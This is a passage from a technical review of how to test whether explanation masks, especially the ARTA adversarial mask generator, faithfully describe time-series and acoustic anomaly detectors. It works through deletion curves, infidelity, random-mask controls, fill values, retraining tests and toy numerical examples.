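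Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compute the area as an average over the number of parts inserted:

area = (1/d) × (score after 1 part + score after 2 parts + … + score after all d parts)

The paper's deletion formula removes the least important parts first and records how much the output changes. If the deletion and insertion curves use the same baseline, this deletion curve is the insertion curve turned upside down, so reporting both adds no information. Removing the most important parts first gives separate information, so that version is the one to use here.

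The eight-step record has no natural ranking, but we can compare two orders that both start inside the window and leave the four healthy steps until last:

| Steps changed so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 8 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order 3, 4, 5, 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Deletion, order 3, 5, 4, 6 | 18 | 36 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Insertion, order 3, 4, 5, 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
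| Insertion, order 3, 5, 4, 6 | 18 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 20.25 |

The order that begins with the worst-case pair does worse on deletion and better on insertion, so the deletion and insertion curves conflict in the same way as comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

An all-or-nothing mask also doesn't rank the unmarked steps, so the order in which they are deleted is arbitrary. Møller and colleagues point out that explanations which pick out a set of features without ranking the rest are less suitable for these curves. On the eight-step record, the mask on steps 3 and 5 leaves six steps tied at zero. With the same mask and detector, the area is 9 if the rest of the window is deleted next (as in the table), 18 if the tied steps are deleted from left to right, and 27 if the four healthy steps are deleted before the rest of the window. ARTA's generator outputs weights between 0 and 1, which do rank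 the steps, but its loss rewards only the effect of the whole mask, so training doesn't ensure that a step with weight 0.6 is more important than one with weight 0.5.

### Infidelity

The tests so far use only the marked set or its order. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, uses the weights as predictions. For each of many random changes to the input, it compares the change in score that the weights imply with the change that the model produces:

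infidelity = average of (implied fall in score − actual fall in score)²

The implied fall is each step's weight times the amount that step was lowered, summed over the steps. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means the weights predicted every change exactly.

Suppose the test on the eight-step record replaces one of the window's four steps at a time with 0, choosing each step equally often. Each replacement lowers a reading by 3. The score stays at 18 when the replaced step is 3 or 6, and rises to 36 when it is 4 or 5.

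| Weights | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 on steps 3 to 6 | 225 |
| 1 on steps 3 and 5 | 193.5 |
| 0 everywhere | 162 |
| −6 on steps 4 and 5 | 0 |

An empty mask does better on infidelity than either of the others. A weight of 1 implies that lowering the reading by 3 lowers the score by 3, which never happens. Lowering steps 4 and 5 raises the score, so the perfect weights are negative, and their size depends on the score's units. Saliency masks have no minus signs or units, so infidelity tests them on predictions they aren't meant to make. An evaluator could first fit a sign and a scale to each mask, but that would require using the detector's responses, and the result would partly reflect the fit.

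Even the perfect weights give the wrong total when two steps change together. Replacing both step 4 and step 5 raises the score by 18, while the weights imply a rise of 36. Any explanation that gives each step one fixed number has this problem when the detector responds to combinations of readings. An adversarial mask marks a set of steps to alter together, so measuring the rise for the whole set tests it more directly.

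### A wood planer and its sound

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues ran a removal test on a real anomaly detector in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, using 7,562 ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer. The detector converts each recording into a spectrogram, a grid of loudness by time and frequency, and tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder and a masked autoencoder, which had to fill in small hidden patches covering 30% of the grid. Both trained only on normal recordings. The ordinary autoencoder detected anomalies slightly better, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.885 against 0.864 over five training runs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

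To create labels for the explanations, people listened to 46 anomalous recordings, inspected their spectrograms and marked the intervals where the fault was clearly audible. Thirty-four of the recordings were of uneven or thick boards, ten were of stuck boards and two were of broken ones. Elrashid and colleagues left out recordings in which the fault was hard to hear, so the labels cover the easier cases.

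They then applied six attribution methods to both autoencoders. An error map shows where the reconstruction was worst. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP use gradients of the reconstruction error, and Grad-CAM uses gradients in the encoder's last convolutional layer. For localisation, they summed each map over frequency, kept the highest peaks in time and checked which seconds of the recording contained a peak. They compared these seconds with the annotations using an F-score, which combines recall (the share of annotated seconds that contained a peak) with precision (the share of seconds containing a peak that were annotated). The best F-score was 0.63 for the masked autoencoder, from its saliency map, and 0.55 for the ordinary autoencoder, from its error map.

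The paper has no random control to compare these numbers with, but a chance level can be estimated. At the cut-off that gave 0.63, eight of a recording's 400 time frames count as peaks. Eight frames chosen at random would fall in about 57% of the ten seconds. Those random peaks would have an F-score of about 0.39 if three of the seconds were annotated and about 0.53 if five were. The saliency map probably located the faults better than chance, but the margin depends on how long the annotated intervals were.

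The faithfulness test replaces the marked region with the autoencoder's own reconstruction of it, runs the detector again and computes

faithfulness = 1 − (error after replacement ÷ original error), or 0 if this is negative

This is comprehensiveness divided by the original score, apart from the rule about negative values. The miniature pump can illustrate this because its toy detector also reconstructs its input. Replacing minutes 3 and 4, the two sides of the jump, with their reconstructions turns the record into 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5. The error falls from 0.33 to 0.04, so the faithfulness is 0.89. Replacing the annotated minutes 4 to 6 gives 0.67. Replacing the worst-case minutes 2 and 5 gives 0, because the detector had reconstructed them perfectly and the replacement changes nothing.

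On the planer, saliency maps and SmoothGrad located the faults well, while Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP gave more faithful but less precise maps. Grad-CAM did worst overall. The masked autoencoder's error map was the most faithful and the most reliable across both kinds of test. With every method, the masked autoencoder's explanations were more faithful than the ordinary autoencoder's, although it was a slightly worse detector. The faithfulness test somewhat favours the error map, because the map marks where the input and reconstruction differ most and the test then swaps one for the other.

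The faithfulness score clips negative values to 0, which would cause two problems for an adversarial mask. First, clipping hides masks whose removal raises the error. If we apply the formula to the eight-step record with 0 as the replacement, steps 3 and 5 get 1 − 36/18 = −1, which becomes 0. The irrelevant steps 1 and 8 also get 0, so a mask whose removal doubles the error would look the same as one whose removal does nothing. Second, clipping inflates averages. A method with a value of 0.5 on one recording and −0.5 on another should average 0, but after clipping it averages 0.25.

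The test's other problem is how it selects the region to replace. Elrashid and colleagues describe two versions. The frame-based version replaces the individual frames that contain peaks and ignores the labels. The segment-based version replaces a whole second only if it contains a peak and overlaps an annotated interval, so a map gets no credit for finding a region outside the annotation that the detector did respond to. With this version, a low value could mean either that the map misdescribes the detector or that the detector misses the fault, and a faithfulness test is supposed to separate those two cases. Only the frame-based version is suitable for a mask that people expect to disagree with the labels.

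### Voltage disturbances

In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) also report localisation and faithfulness separately. Their network is a classifier rather than an anomaly detector, and it sorts voltage waveforms into 15 types of disturbance, such as sags and spikes, plus an undisturbed class. The waveforms are synthetic, and each comes with a clean copy, so subtracting the copy shows exactly which moments are disturbed.

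They tested three methods on 150 waveforms, ten of each type. Occlusion blanks out one stretch at a time, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to random edits. They measured localisation by the share of a map's total weight that falls within the disturbance, and by the intersection over union between the disturbance and an equal number of the map's top-ranked moments. To measure faithfulness, they deleted or restored the waveform one cycle at a time, ten cycles in all, with zero as the baseline, and tracked the probability of the class the network originally predicted.

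| Method | Waveforms | Weight inside | Intersection over union | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 150 | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.309 | 0.487 |
| KernelSHAP | 150 | 0.625 | 0.601 | 0.423 | 0.487 |
| LIME | 64 | 0.816 | 0.741 | 0.469 | 0.769 |

LIME has the best localisation, the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. But 86 of its 150 maps were blank, and its row covers only the other 64 waveforms, which seem to have been easier. On those same 64, occlusion put 0.770 of its weight inside the disturbance and had an insertion area of 0.726, so most of LIME's lead disappears. Occlusion and KernelSHAP, which used the same 150 waveforms, put almost equal shares of their weight inside the disturbance but have very different deletion areas, a difference that the localisation measure alone would not reveal.

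Localization and faithfulness diverged most clearly in another experiment. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 slightly different versions of the trained network and made an occlusion map for each. They then built a cautious map that gives a moment a high weight only if nearly all the individual maps do. Over 3,000 test waveforms, this raised the share of weight inside the disturbance from 0.641 to 0.656. On the 150 waveforms with faithfulness tests, it made the deletion area significantly worse, by 0.017 on matched waveforms. The effects are small, but their direction makes sense, because a map of what many similar networks have in common may not best describe the one in use.

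Long disturbances also inflate the localisation averages. Eight of the 15 types include a disturbance that lasts for nearly the whole waveform, and almost any map scores close to 1 on these. On the other seven types, ordinary occlusion put an average of only 0.23 of its weight inside the disturbance. Scoring a blank or random map on the same waveforms would have shown how much of the overall average came from the length of the disturbances.

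### Random masks of the same size and shape

A rise in the score means little until one knows how often other masks produce the same rise. *NVExplain* compared replacing the time steps that a forecasting model's attention weights ranked highest with replacing random steps. On two of four datasets, the steps chosen by attention passed the faithfulness test less often. On exchange rates, for example, they passed 13.3% of the time, compared with 17.3% for random steps.

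Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, ran deletion tests with a random order and with their own ranking reversed. Reversing a good ranking should make it clearly worse, and it did. But TimeX and TimeX++, two methods that learn to produce masks, did no better than random. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute this to the unusual structure of their classifier. They may be right, but the result still shows that a learned mask can look informative and fail a basic comparison with a random order.

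Random masks have to match the adversarial mask in size, and also in how it is broken up. The eight-step record is small enough to count every possibility:

| Two-step masks | Number | Score 36 when removed | Score 36 when kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 11 | 3 |
| Steps next to each other | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| One step in between, like 3 and 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

When the mask on steps 3 and 5 is tested by removal, how unusual it looks depends on which random pairs it is compared with. Only one of the seven pairs of neighbouring steps does as well, but four of the six pairs with the same spacing as the mask reach 36. The detector reacts to edges, and two separate holes tend to create more edges than one wide hole, wherever they are. The mask stands out more when the test keeps the marked steps, as the search that produced it did. Only three of the 28 pairs reach 36 in that test.

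For a window of 100 time steps, one can make random copies of the adversarial mask by sliding it to random positions, with wraparound at the end of the window, or by keeping the lengths of its marked runs and shuffling the gaps between them. With 99 copies, a mask whose position had nothing to do with the detector would rank first about one time in a hundred. Copies of a weighted mask need the same set of weights, since a mask with larger weights changes the input by a different amount.

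The random copies also guard against scores inflated by the model itself. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure around text classifiers that recognises which kind of test input it has received. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score on its real task stayed at 58.2. The increase came from the system responding differently to edited text, and the words were no better as an explanation.

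ARTA trains its detector in a similar but milder way, though not to game a test. The detector learns to give low scores to windows in which some readings have been replaced with sensor means. If an evaluator makes the same replacement, the score may fall only because the detector has learned to tolerate such edits, and any mask would then have good comprehensiveness. Random masks get the same benefit, so the difference in comprehensiveness between them and the adversarial mask is more informative than either figure alone.

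### Masks on the largest values

Replacing a reading with the sensor's mean changes it by its distance from the mean. A mask on the most extreme readings therefore makes the largest edit possible for its size, and it may change the detector's score a lot even if no search was used to choose the steps. A suitable control is a mask of the same size as the adversarial one that marks the time steps farthest from the mean and is tested in the same way. If the adversarial mask does no better than this control, the user could have found the marked steps from the data without a mask generator.

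On the eight-step record, the four readings of 3 tie for the largest. Picking two of them at random gives a score of 36 half the time, whether one removes the two or keeps only them. This rule often matches the worst case even though it doesn't use the detector.

ARTA's published masks fall mostly on sharp transitions, so they also need to be compared with the largest jumps between successive readings. For an autoencoder, the time steps with the largest reconstruction error provide another simple baseline. This baseline requires only one run of the detector and no second network. If ARTA's masks beat it, that would show that the search had found something the detector's ordinary output doesn't already reveal.

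### Masks on normal inputs

A normal window contains no anomaly, so any rise in its score after masking must come from the detector's reaction to the edit. Normal windows therefore give the cleanest test of a claim about sensitivity. One useful measure compares the share of normal windows that the mask pushes over the alarm threshold with the share for random masks of the same size and shape. This measure avoids dividing by the original score, which may be close to zero when the data are normal.

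Making the same change to a normal input also shows how much of the effect is specific to the alarm. If a machine runs at a steady 3 for all eight steps, the detector scores the record 0. Replacing step 4 with 0 raises the score to 18. In the faulty record, the same replacement raises the score from 18 to 36, also a rise of 18. So the mask on step 4 shows how this detector reacts when a steady signal drops out, and the detector reacts the same way on a healthy machine. An engineer could use that to protect the sensor, but it doesn't explain why this record set off the alarm.

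### What ARTA reports

Hojjati and Armanfard report none of these tests. Their paper gives no scores for comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion, insertion or infidelity, and it doesn't compare the masks with random masks, masks on the largest values or masks on normal windows. Its robustness experiments do alter inputs, for example by replacing between 1% and 20% of the values with extreme ones. But they don't use the masks to choose those values, and they measure how well the detector still finds anomalies. They support the claim that ARTA's detector tolerates noise, but don't test whether its masks describe the detector.

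The sensitivity gap comes closest to testing faithfulness because, much like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, it subtracts the error on the masked window from the error on the original. But Hojjati and Armanfard evaluated it against the labels, so their figures for it measure how well it detects anomalies, not how faithful the mask is.

The claim that the masks are "model-faithful" therefore rests on the generator's training objective and a few pictures. The objective suggests that the masks should raise the score, but training may not have fully achieved it. Testing this would take little extra work because it requires only the trained detector and generator. The test would compare the average rise in score from the generator's masks with the average rise from the same masks moved to random positions, separately for held-out normal windows and faulty ones.

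## Keeping the test independent of the mask

If the test compares ARTA's masks with randomly moved copies by replacing steps with each sensor's mean, it would repeat the generator's training task, which used the same replacement. A good result would show that the training had worked, but it might reveal little about how the detector responds to other changes.

### When the search and the test use the same replacement

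On the eight-step record, a search that replaces each step with 0 in turn will pick step 4 or step 5, because replacing either one raises the score by 18, the largest rise. If the search picks step 4, an evaluator who then replaces that step with 0 is certain to measure the same rise and find that no other step beats it.

This is not a problem for the narrow claim that replacing step 4 with 0 raises the score most, since the test checks exactly that. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same figure to show that step 4 matters to the detector in general, or to rank the mask above explanations not optimised for this test. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point to work by Wang and Wang that treats the result of a removal test as something to optimise. The resulting removal orders change the prediction as much as possible,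 but they are no longer meant to reflect how the model behaves.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) proposes two reference points for removal tests: a random order, and a brute-force search for the order that does best on the test. An adversarial mask is an attempt at that best order, so it should land near the ceiling whenever the search and the test share a replacement value. If the evaluator changes the value after the search, the mask can fail. For single steps of the eight-step record, the results are:

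| Value put in | Rise from replacing step 4 | Average rise over all eight steps | Highest rise from any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the search | 18 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 1.5, the record's mean | 4.5 | −0.56 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Straight line between the neighbours | 0 | −2.25 | 0 |

(At either end of the record, the straight line copies the only neighbour.)

Step 4 has the highest rise, or ties for it, in three of the four rows, so the mask isn't just an accident of choosing 0. But the rise shrinks to a quarter when the fill is the record's mean and disappears when it is a straight line. With a fill of 3, step 4 does worse than a step picked at random. The detector is sensitive to a dropout at step 4, which is a more limited finding than sensitivity to step 4 in general.

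### Occlusion and the sounds of 14 machines

In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on a real anomaly detector, and one of the methods closely resembled the test itself. They used recordings of 14 types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and toy trains, with 1,000 normal recordings of each for training and 200 recordings for testing. The detector is a convolutional network that turns a spectrogram into a list of numbers. Its anomaly score depends on how far those numbers are from the ones for normal recordings.

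Buck and colleagues divided the frequencies up to 8,000 Hz into five equal bands and calculated the average relevance each explanation method gave to each band. Then they set one band at a time to zero, ran the detector again and recorded the absolute change in its score. If a map is faithful, removing the bands it marks as more relevant should change the score more. They measured the agreement between relevance and score change with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

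| Method | How it finds relevance | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Blanks out small patches and records the change in output | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the features in a convolutional layer by their gradients | 0.536 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a silent input and the real one | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies of the input | 0.400 |

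Occlusion came first on nine of the 14 machine types. Buck and colleagues caution that this is partly to be expected, because occlusion and the test both delete part of the spectrogram and measure the change in the output. They think the 0.884 reflects both real faithfulness and this resemblance, but the experiment can't separate the two. Repeating the test with a different fill, such as the machine's average normal spectrum, but the same occlusion maps would help separate them. An adversarial mask would probably gain even more from a test that resembles its own method, because an adversarial search keeps whichever edits change the score most, while occlusion only tries a fixed set of patches.

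Loudness may also contribute to the correlations. All four methods concentrated on low and middle frequencies, which typically hold most of the energy in these recordings, and setting a loud band to zero is a larger edit than zeroing a quiet one. A map of each band's loudness might therefore do well, but the study did not include one as a control. The results for single machines also need some caution because the p-values are erratic. For example, SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.090 on the bandsaw counts as significant, but its 0.751 on the valve does not.

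The test uses the absolute change in the anomaly score when a band is removed, so it measures sensitivity but not whether the score rose or fell. A band whose removal would bring the score below the threshold gets the same credit as one whose removal raises it further above the threshold by the same amount.

### Inputs the detector has never seen

A silent band in the middle of a noisy factory recording is probably new to the detector. If the score changes, the cause may be the missing sound or the unfamiliar gap. This problem particularly affects anomaly detectors because they are designed to react to unfamiliar data.

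*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates the two causes for image classifiers by adding random masks to a removal test. It finds that removing isolated pixels weakens the prediction both by taking away information and by making the image unnatural. An explanation method that marks scattered pixels can therefore score better than one that marks a single patch, even if their pixels are equally useful.

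Hojjati and Armanfard call ARTA's fill, each sensor's mean over the window, "in-distribution" and "statistically neutral", and say it prevents artificial discontinuities. The mean is usually within the sensor's range, but a whole stretch held at that value isn't necessarily normal. The mean of the eight-step record is 1.5, a value the record never takes. Replacing a few steps with the mean can also leave a sudden jump at each end of the flat stretch.

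Suppose a healthy machine's reading alternates between 1 and 3. A detector has learned that successive readings differ by 2, and its score is the sum of the squared departures from that rule. Eight healthy readings score 0. Replacing the fourth and fifth readings with the mean, 2, gives 1, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, which scores 6. Replacing all eight gives a flat line that scores 28. Although 2 is within the healthy range, the detector's training data contained no flat stretches.

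A mean fill can also hide too little. According to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), filling each segment of a photograph with its own mean colour conceals less from a classifier than giving every segment the same fixed colour. The difference grows as the segments get smaller and more uniform. ARTA averages over the whole window, so the problem should be milder. But a sensor that stays near its mean will barely change when the mask replaces its readings with that mean, so the test can't show whether the detector depends on them.

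ARTA's own detector was trained on windows with this fill, including flat stretches where the generator tends to put them. This gives the in-distribution claim some support for this detector and for masks like those used in training. An ordinary autoencoder has not been trained on such windows, and random masks may have shapes that were rare even in the training of ARTA's detector.

To compare baselines, Hojjati and Armanfard trained one version of ARTA with masked values filled by the sensor mean and another with zeros. On their detection measure, where 1 is perfect, the mean fill averaged 0.40 over ten datasets and the zero fill 0.38. The mean fill scored higher on nine datasets but lower on OPP, at 0.35 against 0.37, although they report an improvement on all benchmarks. They attribute the improvement to the mean keeping masked inputs close to real data. However, these scores measure how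 well the trained detectors find anomalies, not whether a mask marks the right steps. They also don't establish that the mean is a natural fill, because a fill can be useful in training without being natural.

A more direct check is to score an input made entirely of baseline values. If this flat line would set off the alarm, the detector treats the filler as anomalous, and a rise in score after masking may come from the filler. A low score doesn't rule out this problem. The eight-step detector gives every flat line a score of 0, but masking part of a steady signal of 3s adds 18. The evaluator should therefore also fill short random stretches of normal windows with baseline values and measure how much the scores rise.

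The main test should then be repeated with several fills, such as the detector's own reconstruction, a stretch copied from a healthy record, a straight line, and noise of a realistic size. On the miniature pump, this would show that the worst-case mask on minutes 2 and 5 has no effect when the fill is the reconstruction.

Some evidence from medical imaging supports using healthy data as the fill. *IBO* (2024) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint realistic non-cancerous tissue over parts of microscope images. The resulting test's ranking of explanation methods was much closer to a reference ranking than those from tests with other fills. But the reference ranking came from intersection over union, which measures localisation, so the closer match is only indirect evidence that a realistic fill makes a better test of faithfulness.

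Cai and colleagues object to changing the fill. Most attribution methods compare the input with a chosen baseline, and a test that removes features in some other way discards the context that gives the explanation its meaning. The objection is fair for ARTA, because a mask that shows where a sensor stuck at its mean would do the most damage may not show where a sudden spike would. It makes sense to report the result with the original fill as a test of the claim about stuck sensors, and the results with other fills separately to show how far that claim extends.

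### Replacement values from an attack

In *AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking), Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) avoid fixed fills by taking the replacement values from an attack on the model. The attack starts from the whole input and adjusts every value over ten steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The result, called the adversarial counterpart, stays within a set distance of the original. They choose this distance so that the classifier performs at about chance when the counterpart replaces the entire input.

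The test of a saliency map copies the counterpart's values into the original at the features the map ranks highest and measures the classifier's accuracy, then repeats this with the features ranked lowest. If the map is faithful, replacing the highest-ranked features should lower accuracy much more. The map's score is the gap between the two accuracies, averaged over masks of increasing size up to half the input, then divided by the accuracy lost when the whole input is replaced.

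Hsieh, Fang and Wei compared this method with zeros and with interpolation from neighbouring values, using nine datasets of images, sounds and brain recordings. Which explanation method scored best often depended on the replacement. In all six settings they summarise, such as sound waveforms and sound spectrograms, the best explanation method with the attack was not the best with either of the other replacements. On spectrograms, plain gradients had the best score with interpolation, 0.657, but scored only 0.003 with the attack.

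Two checks test the replacements themselves. The first uses a random map, which ranks its features arbitrarily, so the gap between its two curves should average zero. For brain recordings masked in time, the gap was 0.126 with zeros, 0.006 with interpolation and 0.003 with the attack. The second is whether explanation methods keep the same ranking when the test damages the lowest-ranked features instead of the highest-ranked ones. The attack gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. On ImageNet, though, interpolation was more consistent for all three networks.

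The random-map check can miss unnatural inputs. On images, zeros had a nearly perfect gap of −0.001. But zeros at random positions caused, on average, 76% of the accuracy loss from replacing the whole image, compared with 53% for the attack. Zeros seem to damage an image wherever they fall, and this damage cancels out of the gap because it is the same for the top and bottom of a random ranking.

The attack's replacement values may also favour maps that show the size of the gradient without its sign. In a linear model, shifting an input by a small fixed amount in the harmful direction changes the output in proportion to the size of that input's weight, regardless of the weight's sign. Maps without the sign won in four of the five settings with sound or brain recordings. Hsieh, Fang and Wei conclude that size can be a better guide to the model's sensitivity than sign. They may be right, but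 the result could also come partly from using gradients to make the replacement values, much as a removal test favours occlusion.

All of their experiments used classifiers. For an anomaly detector, the attack would have to change the anomaly score, and the evaluator would have to decide in advance whether to raise or lower it. On the eight-step record, suppose the attack may move each reading by up to 0.5 to raise the score. One possible counterpart is 0.5, −0.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, −0.5, 0.5, which scores 36. Copying only step 2, 3, 6 or 7 from it into the original raises the score by 3.5, but copying only step 4 raises it by 0.5. A mask on those four steps, which lie beside the two jumps, would therefore do better on the test than one on step 4, even though a dropout at step 4 doubles the score. The test suits claims about small disturbances better than claims about failed sensors. It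 also uses the model to choose the altered input, so it appears to break the rule that Shanklin and colleagues set for faithfulness tests.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different way to deal with unnatural inputs, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replace the features that a map ranks highest in each example of the dataset with filler, retrain the model on the altered data and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on data containing the filler, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. Many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking of features on this test.

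Cai and colleagues reproduced the result on three sets of small images, where three gradient-based methods all did worse than random with 90% of the features removed. They argue that the test itself explains much of this poor performance. A map scores well on ROAR if it finds everything in the data that could help with the task, because the retrained model can learn from whatever is left. But the original model may have used only some of that information.

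Cai and colleagues focus on features with negative scores. An image feature that two classes share may be stronger evidence for the wrong class, and so get a negative score for the correct one. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so these features stay in the image and the new model learns to recognise the class from them. In one picture, the object is still recognisable from the negatively scored pixels that remain.

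One proposal is to keep the highest-ranked features and delete the rest. It also replaces full retraining with a short fine-tuning of the original model, and the version that needs the least computation adjusts only the final classification layer. Fine-tuning with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The summary measure is the area between two accuracy curves, one from keeping the highest-ranked features and the other from removing the features with the largest absolute scores. Integrated Gradients scored highest on the three small datasets, with 72.5, 20.0 and 21.7, compared with 39.5, 5.2 and 0.9 for the next-best method.

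On the larger ImageNet collection, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 for one network but 3.3 for another. One explanation Cai and colleagues consider is that contributions cancel. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives neither input any credit, because their effects cancel at every point on the path from the baseline. The eight-step detector applies the same function to each pair of neighbours, and steps 4 and 5 lose their credit in the same way.

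Cai and colleagues treat the strong results for Integrated Gradients on the small datasets as support for their test, since theory predicts that this method should do well. But Integrated Gradients measures each feature against a baseline, and the test uses the same baseline to remove features. This shared baseline may explain part of the method's lead, even after fine-tuning.

Retraining is harder to apply to an anomaly detector. The detector learns from normal data without labels, so there is no classification accuracy to measure afterwards. One can measure how well the new detector finds labelled anomalies, but then the result depends on the labels again. In the machine-sound study, Buck and colleagues trained and tested their detector with one frequency band missing at a time. For half of the machine types, leaving out the lowest band cut the average area under the ROC curve from 73.5%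 to 63.0%, while leaving out the highest band raised it to 76.8%. For the other half, leaving out the highest band cut it from 72.0% to 69.0%. These figures show how useful each band is to a new detector, but a faithful explanation has to describe the original, which may have used the bands differently.

### Switching off parts of the model

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, leave the input unchanged and switch off the parts of the model that process the hidden region. They designed the method for convolutional networks, where each value in a layer depends on a small patch of the previous layer. As the image passes through the network, the method tracks which values come from hidden pixels and sets them to zero at several points. This avoids having to choose a fill for the image, and if nothing is hidden, the output is identical to the original network's.

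They used the method with three networks and 150 images from each of three datasets to find the smallest set of pixels that is enough for a classification. They then pasted each set onto 100 plain-coloured backgrounds and counted how often the classification stayed the same. On average, the sets found by switching off parts of the network were 30–40% more robust than those from other approaches. The results also confirm that the fill matters, because no single masking value was best for every network and dataset. In one example, a network still recognised a platypus from every pixel set found with ordinary fills, although none contained any part of the animal.

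Pasting the sets onto other photographs was a much harder test. At the strictest confidence level, the classification stayed the same only about 20% of the time. Chanchal and colleagues also describe three limitations. At the edge of the hidden region, some values mix hidden and visible pixels, so the program has to keep or discard both together. The method needs access to the model's internals, and so far it works only for convolutional networks. Zeros inside a network could also be unusual input for later layers, in which case the method would only move the problem to those layers.

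The eight-step detector is simple enough that we can switch off a step by hand, leaving out every difference that involves it. Switching off step 3 removes one of the two jumps and lowers the score from 18 to 9. Switching off step 4 removes two differences that are both zero, so the score stays at 18. The worst-case effect of step 4 disappears because it came entirely from the new edges around the inserted 0. Switching off a step is therefore a good way to find what produced the score, but a poor way to predict the effect of a real dropout, where the detector would receive the 0.

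ARTA's detector is an LSTM, so it would need a new version of the method. An LSTM passes a running summary from each step to the next, which soon mixes information from a hidden step with everything else. Skipping the hidden steps would put readings side by side that were originally separated in time, creating another kind of unnatural input.

### Checking a mask generator

A generator may miss the worst case for a particular window. An evaluator can check by running a fresh search on that window with the same fill, size limit and aim, then dividing the rise from the generator's mask by the rise from the best mask found. The search should include the generator's mask as a starting point so that it never returns a worse one. Its best mask may still fall short of the true worst case, which would make the generator look better than it is. For simple masks, an evaluator can try every possibility.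 An unbroken run of 10 steps fits into a 100-step window in only 91 positions. Hojjati and Armanfard don't report such a comparison.

A generator may also produce nearly the same mask for every input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) saw this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* with INVASE, a method that trains one network to select features and another to make predictions from them. On handwritten digits, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. Swapping masks between windows would show whether ARTA has this fault. If Tuesday's mask raises the score of Monday's window as much as Monday's own mask does, Monday's mask may show a general weakness of the detector, but it doesn't explain anything specific to Monday's window.

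ARTA trains its generator only on normal windows, so the comparison with a fresh search needs separate results for normal windows and for each type of fault. Adding a fault to a normal window in small increments can also show when the generator's masks start to do worse than the search's. If the generator's masks achieve 90% of the best rise on normal windows but 40% on faulty ones, they are useful for finding weak points in normal operation but shouldn't accompany alarms. In a plant where alarms are rare, the generator's speed matters little, so the operator could run a fresh search after each alarm.

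A less obvious fault is that a mask can reveal the answer through its position. Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this with L2X, another method that trains a selecting network and a predicting network together. When L2X could reveal only one pixel of each handwritten digit, it still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel's value can't contain that much information. The selecting network had recognised the digit from the full image and chosen a pixel position to indicate it, and the predicting network had learned which positions corresponded to which digits. Jethani and colleagues also prove that one selected feature is enough whenever the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

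To detect the code, they train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel has an even chance of being hidden. These random masks are unrelated to the digit, so the evaluator has no code to learn. On the pixels chosen by L2X, its accuracy was 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3% under the same check. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predicting network on random masks from the start, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

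The methods that train both networks together can also leave out a feature that determines which others matter. In one experiment, the sign of an eleventh variable determined which of the other ten affected the outcome. The jointly trained methods marked that variable in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and dataset, while REAL-X marked it every time. The selecting network could read the variable and pass on only the relevant group, and the predicting network could then choose the right rule based on which features it received.

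A retraining test doesn't protect against a mask that encodes the detector's prediction in its choice of features. The new model sees the selected features during training and can learn the code too, as Jethani and colleagues point out about ROAR. An evaluator who retrains or fine-tunes a detector should therefore train it with random masks.

ARTA's generator is less likely to develop a code, because it competes with the detector and neither network receives labels. But its masks could still reveal the outcome when used to calculate a new score. For example, the improvement on OPP from mask-weighted scoring may come only from heavier masks on anomalous windows. Rescaling every mask to the same total weight would test this, because a gain that came only from heavier masks would disappear.

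A detector that isn't retrained can't learn a code, but it can react to the outline of a mask. Keeping only steps 3 and 5 of the eight-step record and setting the rest to 0 gives a score of 36. A healthy record that stays at 3 scores 0 unmasked but also scores 36 under the same mask, so the mask's outline produces that score even without a fault.

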